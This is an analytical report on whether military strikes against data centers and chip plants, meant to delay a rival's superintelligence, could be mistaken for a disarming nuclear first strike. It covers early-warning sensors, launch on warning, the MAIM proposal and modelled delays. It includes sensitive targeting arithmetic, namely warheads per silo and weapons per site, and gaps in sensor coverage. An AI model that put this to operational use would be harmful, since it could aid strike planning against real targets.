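# Whether a Strike Campaign Large Enough to Slow AI Would Resemble a Disarming First Strike

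## What a disarming first strike is and how a state would recognize one

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear forces that it cannot retaliate effectively. The United States and Russia constantly watch for one using satellites, radars and command centers. Some strategists now suggest that destroying the data centers where a rival is building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be another reason for a large-scale attack on a nuclear power's home territory. "Compute campaign" here means a series of such physical strikes on data centers and possibly on the plants that make their chips.

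Suppose a campaign against data centers begins with two hundred missiles. Officers in the victim's warning center count them and see that they are headed far inland, where the country has both data centers and missile silos. The attacker's government calls to say that the missiles are aimed at data centers and carry only conventional warheads. If the missiles are ballistic and come from another continent, the first will land in about half an hour. Could the officers, or the leader they report to, tell from the evidence they have whether the caller is telling the truth?

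The problem of recognition is that a government might mistake a strike campaign against AI for a disarming first strike. A government might also identify the attack correctly and still respond with nuclear weapons, but that would be a choice rather than a mistake and raises different issues.

### What a disarming strike has to destroy

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, which CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes as the ability to withstand a nuclear attack and still launch a devastating counterstrike. A disarming strike is an attempt to remove that ability through a counterforce attack, which targets nuclear weapons, their bases and their command rather than cities or industry. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways states protect their nuclear forces: hardening them in silos and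 bunkers, hiding them or keeping them moving, and building more than an enemy could hope to destroy.

A disarming first strike on the United States may require hundreds of warheads for missile silos alone. The country has 450 silos, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026), and each is at least one aim point, a spot at which an attacker directs one or more weapons. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. If each warhead hits or misses independently, an attacker with the 1985 odds would have needed about 25 warheads per silo to have a 90 percent chance of destroying it. An enemy that matched today's American accuracy could fire one warhead at each of the 450 silos and leave about 45 standing, or fire two at each, 900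 in all, and leave four or five.

Mobile launchers pose a different difficulty because the attacker has to find them first. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes in *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2013), a paper on American plans for fast, very long-range non-nuclear weapons, that the United States flew almost 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War without one confirmed kill. Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing have since made hiding harder, though they still call finding mobile forces a major challenge. Submarines are easy to hit in port but hard to find at sea, and bombers are exposed while they are on the runway. The Heritage Foundation's map of major American nuclear bases marks only eight places, including two submarine ports and the headquarters of Strategic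 Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

The remaining targets are command posts, where a few weapons might greatly weaken a state's ability to retaliate. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, describes a decapitation attack as one that kills the president and the designated successors and damages the command network badly enough to prevent retaliation. He considers it probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in a nuclear war. He adds that the fixed alternatives to the Pentagon's command center are well known to America's adversaries and would probably be among the targets, which is why the United States also keeps command posts on aircraft. A defender therefore can't assume its deterrent is safe just because an attack is too small to destroy its silos.

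There is also no fixed number of weapons at which an attack becomes disarming. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, argues that one cannot simply say that a state has or lacks a given amount of counterforce capability. The result depends on how far the victim has hardened and dispersed its forces, on the attacker's accuracy, yield and tactics, and on whether the victim waits out the attack or fires first. An attack with two hundred missiles could look fatal to a country with a few dozen launchers, even though it could not eliminate the American arsenal.

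A disarming strike depends on surprise because most nuclear forces can escape if they get warning. Bombers can take off, submarines can put to sea, mobile launchers can scatter, and missiles in silos can be launched. Acton uses the term tactical surprise, meaning that the adversary has too little warning to take effective countermeasures. An attacker who wants to disarm an enemy would also want the weapons to arrive in one salvo, so that the defender has no time between hits to move what is left. Data centers can't escape in this way. Warning would help their owner's air defenses and might give people time to copy model files or truck some chips away, but a campaign against compute could still work without surprise, while a disarming strike could not.

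### What the defender can observe, and when

Evidence of a disarming first strike arrives in stages, and some of it may come days ahead. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, released under freedom of information law, that defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent. This warning usually comes from intelligence sources, minutes, days or longer beforehand. Preparations for nuclear use can be conspicuous. The analyst William Alberque told Reuters that "there would be a huge signature for potential use" of the Russian weapons that a special branch of the defense ministry controls (*How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, The Star, 2024).

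The absence of such a signature would be only modest evidence of a compute campaign, because missiles in silos and on submarines at sea already carry their warheads and need no visible preparation. An attacker planning only conventional strikes might also disperse its nuclear forces to protect them from retaliation. Acton, Li and Zhao warn in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) that the other side can mistake this protective step for preparation to use nuclear weapons.

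Infrared satellites detect a missile launch by the heat of the rocket motors. The instruction that Hayes analyzes divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from background noise such as solar glare), discrimination and notification. Operators prefer to have two satellites view the same plume from different angles, which lets them locate the missile in three dimensions and identify its type more reliably. Within minutes they can report how many missiles have risen and from where, but not what the missiles carry. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten American interests from launches that don't, so it doesn't distinguish a salvo bound for data centers from one bound for silos, because both count as threatening.

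The American rule, called dual phenomenology, requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before any retaliatory launch, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* explains. Satellites provide the first confirmation and ground radars the second. The rule protects against a faulty sensor or a trick of the light, but not against misreading a real attack, since two hundred conventional missiles would pass both checks.

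Radar tracks also let the defender predict where missiles will land, which is the most useful evidence available before impact. Once a ballistic missile's motor burns out, its speed and direction largely determine its path, so each new radar reading narrows the estimate. If the predicted areas cover the silo fields, the caller in the opening scene is lying, but if they cover industrial suburbs and miss every nuclear base, the caller's story becomes much more credible. How much more depends on the precision of the estimate and the distance between the data centers and the nearest base or command post. Warning crews also deliberately trade speed against certainty. For short-range missiles in a war zone, commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster, under a policy called "assured" warning. For attacks on the homeland, the instruction repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information,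 which Hayes thinks is often misleading because real information usually arrives degraded.

All of this describes ballistic missiles. A compute campaign could use other weapons, and several of them skip the middle stages altogether.

| Weapon | At launch | In flight | What the defender may learn before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Satellites detect the rocket's heat | Radars track it once it clears the horizon | Number, origin and likely impact area, but not the warhead |
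| Hypersonic glider | Satellites detect the heat of its booster | It flies too low for early-warning radars | Number and origin, but not the destination |
| Cruise missile | The aircraft or ship that carries it may be visible | It flies low, and radar coverage is patchy | Perhaps a late track, perhaps nothing |
| Stealth bomber | Activity at its base may be visible | It may evade early-warning systems | Perhaps nothing |
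| Small drones released near the target | Long-range sensors have nothing to detect | Detection depends on local sensors | Usually nothing |

A glider is a weapon that is lifted by a rocket, then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way. Acton explains in his paper on prompt strike that satellites would detect the launch, but the glider would then fly too low for the early-warning radars, making its path unobservable and unpredictable. The defender would know that an attack was under way but would have no good estimate of where it was going. General Gregory Guillot, who heads the American and Canadian air defense command NORAD, described a proposed network of undersea, ground and space sensors as "the first capability that we think will reliably and accurately track hypersonic missiles" (GovExec, 2025), which implies that existing sensors cannot.

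The same general told Congress that he envisaged tracking aircraft and cruise missiles from space and with over-the-horizon radars, according to The Watch (2025), a NORAD-linked magazine. Hayes calls it "dubious" whether the present system, which focuses on ballistic missiles, can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. Asked in August 2026 whether he could defend the homeland against a drone swarm, NORAD's Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard said "No" and explained that "we don't have the sensors", according to TWZ's *U.S. Not Prepared to Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland* (2026).

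The defender learns more from the first impacts than from any earlier evidence. The United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear detonations, and its procedures require an assessment of every detonation. If the first twenty warheads land and no sensor registers a nuclear explosion, the defender knows that those twenty were conventional or failed. People on the ground can report what they hit. But this evidence doesn't establish what the weapons still in the air are carrying or what they will hit. Conventional warheads also don't rule out a disarming strike. Lieber and Press note that accuracy now allows attackers, in some cases, to destroy nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

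Later waves of strikes would give the state more evidence of the attacker's aim. A campaign against computing might go on for days as the owner repairs and replaces machines, while an attacker trying to disarm the enemy has strong reason to strike its nuclear forces at the outset, before they disperse. A second day of strikes on data centers that left the silos untouched would be hard to reconcile with a disarming strike. But a campaign that long would probably also hit air defense radars and communications to clear a way for aircraft, which would make the attacker's aim harder to judge. Acton, Li and Zhao use the term "misinterpreted warning" for the danger that a state will strike sensors or communication links for conventional reasons and the victim will mistake their loss for the opening of a nuclear attack.

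### Launch on warning

How much of this evidence a leader can use depends on when the leader decides. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet ones could destroy them, and the first big warning radars then gave about fifteen minutes' notice. The physicist Richard Garwin thought launch on warning would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*, according to National Security Archive (2019), a collection on the policy's critics.

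Launch under attack, as the Pentagon calls this option, requires sensors, missiles that can fire within minutes, a reachable leader with authority to order their use, and communication links that last long enough to carry the order. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, examines the roughly thirty minutes between a Russian launch and impact in the United States. Even when everything works, confirming the attack, ruling out a false alarm and sending the order take up most of that time, and the president has two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

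Few states can launch on warning. According to *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020), only the United States and Russia had the equipment and procedures for it in 2020, and China may have been moving the same way. The Jamestown Foundation now describes China as developing such a posture. A state that cannot launch on warning, or chooses not to, has to absorb the first strike. Edelman notes that Cold War ideas of stability assumed this, with each side holding forces that could survive a first strike and then retaliate. A leader who waits has much more evidence for recognizing a disarming strike, including what the first weapons hit and whether they were nuclear. Launching on warning means deciding from only the number of incoming weapons, where they came from and where they are predicted to land.

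A state that does not detect stealth bombers or drones cannot launch on warning of them, so to that extent they are less likely to provoke a hasty decision. But when the first explosions occur, the state will not know how many more weapons are coming or where they are headed.

### Warhead, destination and target ambiguity

*Silver Bullet?* (Acton 2013), written during the US debate over prompt conventional weapons, sorts the possible misreadings into warhead ambiguity, destination ambiguity and target ambiguity.

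Warhead ambiguity occurs when the defender cannot tell whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional. It is greatest with dual-capable weapons, which can carry either kind of warhead, and with conventional weapons that closely resemble nuclear ones.

Destination ambiguity arises when the defender cannot tell where a weapon in flight will land. Acton had in mind a third state that watches a maneuverable weapon and wrongly concludes that it is the target. In a compute campaign, the victim knows which country is under attack but not which site. A glider seen only at launch might be going to a data center or to a command bunker an hour's drive away, so this report uses the term for both kinds of uncertainty.

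Target ambiguity can persist after a weapon lands, because the defender may see what was struck and still wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were the intended target. Acton's example is a conventional war in which the attacker hits conventional forces that share a command system with nuclear ones. He wrote in 2013 that Chinese nuclear missiles and anti-ship missiles reportedly share such a system, so Beijing could mistake an American attack meant to protect aircraft carriers for an attempt to cut it off from its nuclear arsenal. Such sharing is common. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American nuclear command network contains more than 200 separate systems, and a government finding that most of the network also serves conventional missions. Data centers are further removed from nuclear forces than the targets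 in Acton's example, since most are civilian. Strikes on them would still be ambiguous if they also cut power or fiber lines that a nuclear base depends on, or if the defender believed that a particular data center did military work.

Most public debate has been about the risk that a conventional weapon would be mistaken for a nuclear one. Acton argued in 2013 that this focus was a mistake and that other escalation risks were more serious in a conflict with Russia or China. He also argued that gliders increase the risk of escalation overall because nobody can tell where they are going, even though their flat paths help distinguish them from nuclear ballistic missiles.

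In his 2020 report, Acton also distinguishes ambiguity before launch, which can last for weeks while weapons sit on runways, launchers or ships, from ambiguity after launch, which lasts minutes. In either period the defender can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). Both mistakes have happened before launch. In 1962 the CIA spotted Soviet coastal defense missiles in Cuba and assessed all of them as conventional, when about eighty had nuclear warheads, so the American invasion plans underestimated the defenses. In 2017 North Korea called an exercise with American B-1B bombers a "surprise nuclear strike drill", more than two decades after those aircraft had lost their nuclear role. Acton finds that when analysts can't decide, leaders tend, out of prudence, to assume the weapons are nuclear.

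He thinks the period before launch is probably the more dangerous of the two, partly because leaders have time to do something rash but short of nuclear war, such as ordering a nuclear alert or making a threat. Mistakes made before launch can also persist after it. A state that has wrongly classed the bombers on its rival's airfields as nuclear-armed will probably still believe it after they take off.

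Acton reports a long and rather bad-tempered dispute about ambiguity after launch. Optimists say that even if Russia mistook a small conventional attack for a nuclear one, it would have no rational reason to reply at once, because its deterrent would not be in jeopardy. Pessimists answer that Russia might read a limited strike as the prelude to a large one, and that even a small chance of nuclear war is unacceptable. The optimists' argument works for a handful of missiles, but it depends entirely on the attack being small. A campaign against compute may have to be larger than that to delay AI by much, and the defender would then have to judge the attack by something other than its size.

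### The test

At each stage, from preparations to later waves, the same test applies: does what the defender sees fit a compute campaign better than it fits a disarming strike? In the language of probability, this asks for a likelihood ratio. The odds that a defender should give to a disarming strike, once it has seen some piece of evidence E, are

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | disarming strike) ÷ P(E | compute campaign)

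where P(E | disarming strike) is the chance of seeing E if the attack really is a disarming strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compute campaign would produce predicted impact areas clear of every nuclear base nine times in ten, and a disarming strike only one time in fifty, through sensor error or deception. Such a reading would cut the odds of a disarming strike by a factor of 45. A raw count of two hundred missiles, if both attacks would produce it equally often, leaves the odds where they were.

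Even a large shift may not be enough for a leader with three minutes to decide, because the two possible errors have such different consequences. Launching on a false reading would start a nuclear war, while a leader who waits through a real disarming strike could lose the silo force.

The telephone call in the opening scene is weak evidence of which attack is under way. An attacker targeting data centers would want to make that call, but so would an attacker targeting silos who hoped to delay the response by half an hour. The call would help much only if the caller offered something the defender could check before impact, such as a list of targets that matches the radar tracks.

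## How many targets a campaign to slow AI would have to hit

The figure of two hundred missiles in the opening scene was invented. The number a real campaign would need depends on the attacker's goal. Hitting a single data center might be enough to show that a threat is serious. Holding a rival back for years would take far more strikes, because the rival would rebuild, use its surviving chips more efficiently and keep improving its software.

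### The strike proposals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the core argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, so they will forcibly prevent it, with cyberattacks on data centers or even physical strikes on the computing and power supplies that frontier training needs. The proposal is partly a forecast, since Hendrycks and his coauthors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that states already face this situation. It also advises governments to prepare the means and make the threat plain,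 so that no state tries for sole control of superintelligence.

The proposal orders those means by severity, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if leading projects become very resistant to hacking and infiltration, deterrence would depend "solely on threatening ballistic attacks", a situation it considers dangerously unstable.

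Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise states to build large data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with their missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Following this advice could make it harder to tell an incoming strike on data centers from one on silos, because both would be aimed at remote areas.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM does not work like nuclear deterrence. He adds that China could very likely steal an advanced American model today if it wanted to, because a trained model is a set of files. Bombing the chips that run a model would not destroy a copy stored somewhere the attacker doesn't know about.

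The second proposal is more cautious than its press coverage suggests. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, might affect competition between the United States and China. It recommends an exercise, based on imagined scenarios, to explore when and how Washington might act to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. Neither the executive summary nor the introduction mentions bombing data centers.

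The press attributes stronger language to Stokes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage a leading state's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes reasons there that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

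At an online event, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which reporters took to include military strikes on Chinese data centers. The report's published recommendation is to run an exercise, and it doesn't specify how many sites the United States would strike or how much time it would hope to gain. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), nevertheless includes an AI-generated summary that describes the report as suggesting strikes and says that critics widely called the recommendation reckless.

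### How much delay strikes would buy

A simulation from July 2026, called the delay model from here on, estimates what strikes on compute would achieve. Compute means computing capacity, which analysts count in arithmetic operations or in chips. The simulation begins with a finish line, the amount of effective compute a country needs to train an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, or one that is superintelligent. Effective compute combines hardware and software:

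effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If researchers find an algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency doubles and each chip does the work that two did before.

The next input is a forecast of the world's physical compute, divided among countries. China starts with about 14 percent. The model lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, assuming that tighter controls will partly close off legal chip imports, smuggling and rented access to machines abroad. The starting share is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.) At the top of that range, China would have nearly a quarter of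 the world's compute, and an American attacker would have much more to destroy than the model assumes.

The simulation takes software progress from a separate model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, so destroying chips slows software as well as hardware. The simulation removes part of the defender's compute on a chosen date, recalculates both kinds of progress, and measures how much later the defender crosses the finish line. It tests three sizes of attack, with two versions of the smallest.

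| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Result in the delay model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay, because new machines soon make up the loss |
| Minimal, chip plants only | The leading plants that make and package AI chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centers and chip plants together | A peak not much higher, but the strike stays effective until later |
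| Maximal | The same, then 90 percent of new compute every month | Much the most effective |

The chip plants matter because most of the compute that will exist in a few years has not been built yet. The world has perhaps ten leading plants, and destroying them would probably cut off more than 90 percent of new AI chips for years. The most important ones belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, and missiles bound for Taiwan would not look like an attack on American silos. But striking the plants works best early, when the attacker has the least evidence that its rival is close to anything dangerous. By the time the attacker has that evidence, the defender has installed most of the chips it needs, so the attacker has to hit data centers instead.

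In the simulation, strikes in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most about three years. The range for strikes at any date is roughly one to five years. A strike large enough to cause such a delay would have to hit several dozen sites, counting both data centers and chip plants, and an attacker might have to hit several buildings at each site. China would have to hit considerably more sites than the United States would, because the United States has much more compute.

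The model's delays depend on the percentage of national compute destroyed, regardless of how many sites that takes, so "several dozen" is a separate and looser estimate than the three years. The three-year maximum also depends on software improving very quickly near the end, as AI takes over more of the research. If software progress needed large amounts of hardware at every step, the same strikes would cause longer delays.

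### A defender that keeps building

The estimated number of targets depends most on the assumption that the defender keeps building data centers as planned after the attack. Private investors and insurers might well refuse to fund or insure new data centers once the enemy has shown it will bomb them. The government would then have to pay, and if it didn't, even a modest strike could cause a long delay.

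If construction does continue, simple arithmetic shows how quickly it makes up a one-time loss. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that a country's whole stock of compute grows at this rate and that a strike destroys a fraction *f* of it without affecting construction. After *t* years, the country's stock is behind its old schedule by

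lag in years = −ln(1 − *f* ÷ 2.5^*t*) ÷ ln 2.5

| Share of compute destroyed | Lag immediately after | Lag one year later | Lag two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 90 percent | 30 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 99 percent | 60 months | 7 months | 2 months |

A country that lost 90 percent of its machines would fall back to where it had been two and a half years before, but a year later it would be only six months behind. To destroy 99 percent, the attacker would have to find and hit many small sites, and a year later the defender would be about three weeks further behind. These lags count only hardware. The defender would also lose the research it couldn't do while its machines were gone, so the true delay would be somewhat longer. The strike would hurt a defender most if it were close to a breakthrough, because the lag is greatest at the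 start.

If the attacker keeps striking after the first attack and destroys 90 percent of every new batch of machines, the defender's stock stays at a tenth of its planned size and the lag stays at 30 months for as long as the strikes continue. For an attacker who wants to slow AI for years, continuing to strike matters much more than making the first strike as thorough as possible.

The defender can also pool its surviving compute. In the delay model, the government takes nine-tenths of that compute, and of any built later, and gives it to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After an attack on chip plants alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

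Present-day figures make it plausible that a country could lose most of its AI chips and still supply one leading project. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers total about 6.1 million. Manufacturers had delivered about 15 million worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If a country with 10 million H100-equivalents lost 90 percent of them, it could pool nine-tenths of the remaining million to give one project 900,000, about as much as OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025.

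A country that pooled its surviving chips would lose most of its commercial AI services. The chips would probably be scattered over many smaller sites with slow connections between them, which would make it hard to train one large model. Training across such sites may become easier, however. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and better methods of training across distant machines will at some point make big data centers unnecessary for advancing AI, so it concludes that deterrence can slow AI but can't permanently halt it.

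### Whether a few huge sites would be enough

Someone who favors strikes could answer that the attacker doesn't need to destroy 90 percent of anything, because the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips in one place. If only a few sites are large enough, hitting them would stop those runs.

The trend supports this argument. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while new capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If both trends hold, the largest site's share of the world's compute will grow by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI projects that the record will rise from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The largest sites are also slow to replace, since they take most of two years to go from empty land to operation.

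Epoch AI's public database currently covers 99 AI data centers, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest account for about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent. All 99 together hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range from 30 to 79 percent. If compute is proportional to power, the five largest sites hold about 13 percent of the world total. In November 2025 it took 13 large American sites to reach 15 percent, so concentration seems to be increasing.

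More than half of the compute would still be outside the database, much of it probably at sites of less than 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says it often misses. At 100 megawatts each, the missing capacity would fill about 180 more sites worldwide, with an uncertainty range of about 40 to 370. Ownership is a poor guide to the number of targets. Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, but each spreads its chips over many places.

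China's compute appears to be more dispersed. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that in 2023 the country had 633 hyperscale and large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing centres". Most of the 633 do ordinary computing and would not be targets, but they have power and cooling, so China could move AI chips into them. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site. China would need around thirty sites of that size to hold its estimated stock of AI chips.

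Whether destroying the short list of sites is enough depends on what the largest sites do. If the final training run is the bottleneck, destroying the one or two sites capable of it stops the project until another large site opens, and several are usually under construction at once. If the bottleneck is experiments, destroying the short list achieves much less, because researchers can run many separate experiments at smaller sites. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A strike on the largest sites would therefore interrupt a particular model but let much of the research continue. It could make sense for an attacker who needs a delay of a few months, perhaps to force a negotiation, but it is unlikely to cause a delay of several years.

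### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Large commercial data centers have already been attacked in one war. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by striking close to it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can keep running. In the Emirates the strikes disabled two of the three zones at the same time, and services designed to survive the loss of a single zone failed or slowed down. Amazon tried to restore some of them with software changes that didn't require repairing the buildings. It urged customers to move their work to other parts of the world and warned that full recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical.

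The attack showed that a few drones can put a data center out of service, and that planning for one failure at a time offers limited protection against an enemy who causes several at once. It is weaker evidence about how many weapons would destroy a site permanently. A building can lose power and flood while many of its chips remain usable, and an attacker who wants years of delay has to destroy the chips.

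The case is also weak evidence on whether an AI project could recover as a cloud customer does. A bank that loses its servers in Dubai can rent others in Frankfurt because it needs only a tiny part of Amazon's capacity. An AI developer can keep copies of a partly trained model in several places and resume from the latest one. But if the training run was using most of the developer's chips, it would not have enough left elsewhere to continue at the same scale.

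### From sites to weapons

A count of sites is still some way from a count of weapons. The simplest conversion is

weapons = sites × aim points per site × weapons per aim point ÷ fraction arriving

The number of aim points per site can be large because a "site" may be a whole campus. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other, usually within about ten kilometers. It estimates about 147 megawatts per building at one large campus, and at that size a one-gigawatt campus would have about seven buildings. The number of weapons per aim point depends on the building's size, the weapon's power and accuracy, and whether the attacker wants to disable the machines or destroy them. The fraction arriving accounts for malfunctions and weapons that air defenses shoot down.

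Both sets of inputs below are invented. They show how far the answer moves within assumptions that a planner might find reasonable.

| Invented case | Sites | Aim points per site | Weapons per aim point | Fraction arriving | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 40 |
| High | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 800 |

The high case needs twenty times as many weapons as the low case but has only a little more than three times as many sites. Most of the difference comes from the number of weapons needed per site. The short list of 12 sites would need 12 × 8 × 2 ÷ 0.8 = 240 weapons with the high case's other inputs, while the long list of 40 would need only about 133 with the low case's.

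This weakens the argument that concentration keeps an attack small. Concentration reduces the number of sites, but each site is bigger and usually has more aim points. If a company moves the same machines from ten small campuses to one very large one, the number of buildings may hardly change. An attacker would still have fewer places to find and fewer areas to fight its way into. The predicted impact points would also be closer together, which could make it easier for the defender's warning officers to see that none were near a nuclear base.

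Neither total includes decoys, weapons used against air defenses, or weapons the attacker holds back. The defender could also see far fewer missiles or aircraft than the number of weapons, since one bomber can carry many bombs.

### One salvo or months of strikes

Eight hundred weapons could arrive in an hour or over a year. At any moment, the defender has to interpret a salvo, meaning the weapons launched close enough together to look like one attack.

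An attacker who relies on a single salvo needs extra weapons to cover failures. The low case has 36 aim points, and each weapon has a 90 percent chance of arriving. If the attacker fires one weapon at each point and failures are independent, the chance that all 36 arrive is only about 2 percent. Firing two at each point raises the chance that at least one arrives at any given point to 99 percent, but takes 72 weapons. The figure of 40 is the average number of weapons needed by an attacker who can check the damage after each wave and fire again only at the points it missed.

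A compute campaign can proceed in waves because, unlike a disarming strike, it doesn't depend on surprise. Under the delay model, the attacker also has a strong reason to continue, since the effect of a single strike fades as the defender rebuilds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after an opening salvo of 40 weapons the attacker strikes two newly opened sites each month, with three aim points per site, and that nine in ten weapons arrive. The attacker would need about seven weapons a month. After three years it would have used about 280 in total, without ever launching more than 40 at once.

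An attacker can therefore fire smaller salvos over a longer period, but only if it is prepared to keep bombing a nuclear power for years. The monthly number would probably rise above seven. A government whose data centers are attacked repeatedly has good reason to build smaller ones, place them farther apart or put them underground, and each of these measures means the next wave needs more weapons. An attacker that expected this, or doubted that its own leaders would sustain a long war, would want to do as much damage as possible on the first day, which pushes the opening salvo back toward the hundreds.

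## What past false alarms show about reading the size of an attack

If a country were attacked with an opening salvo of several hundred weapons, its leaders would first see a number on a screen. American and Russian officers have several times had to interpret such numbers within minutes when no attack was under way. In 1979 and 1980, American screens showed hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and in 1995 a Russian radar detected a single rocket. The officers doubted the warnings mainly because the number was too small for a real first strike or because a second kind of sensor detected nothing.

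### Large attacks that existed only on screens

On the morning of November 9, 1979, a test scenario somehow got into NORAD's live warning system. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that screens at NORAD and two Pentagon command centers showed a massive Soviet strike on the American command system and nuclear forces, that is, a disarming first strike.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979), that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, so they began the procedures for "a mass missile raid". The number gave them no reason to doubt the display because it was about what they expected in a real attack.

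During the false alarm of November 9, 1979, satellites and radars were working normally, and neither had detected a missile. Officers at other command posts noticed discrepancies within sixty seconds, and a conference of duty officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes. Both times are well within the half hour that a missile from the Soviet Union would need, though submarine missiles could arrive much sooner. At least ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard.

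The 1980 alarm was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that six minutes after the first false display, the count reached 2,020. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already. A faulty chip was randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

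*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), lists three observations that convinced the command posts the alert was false: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Officers recognized the error within two or three minutes, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). Bomber crews still started their engines, because the Air Force had to protect its aircraft on any warning, however doubtful. Officers took 32 minutes to close the conference, longer than a real attack would have allowed.

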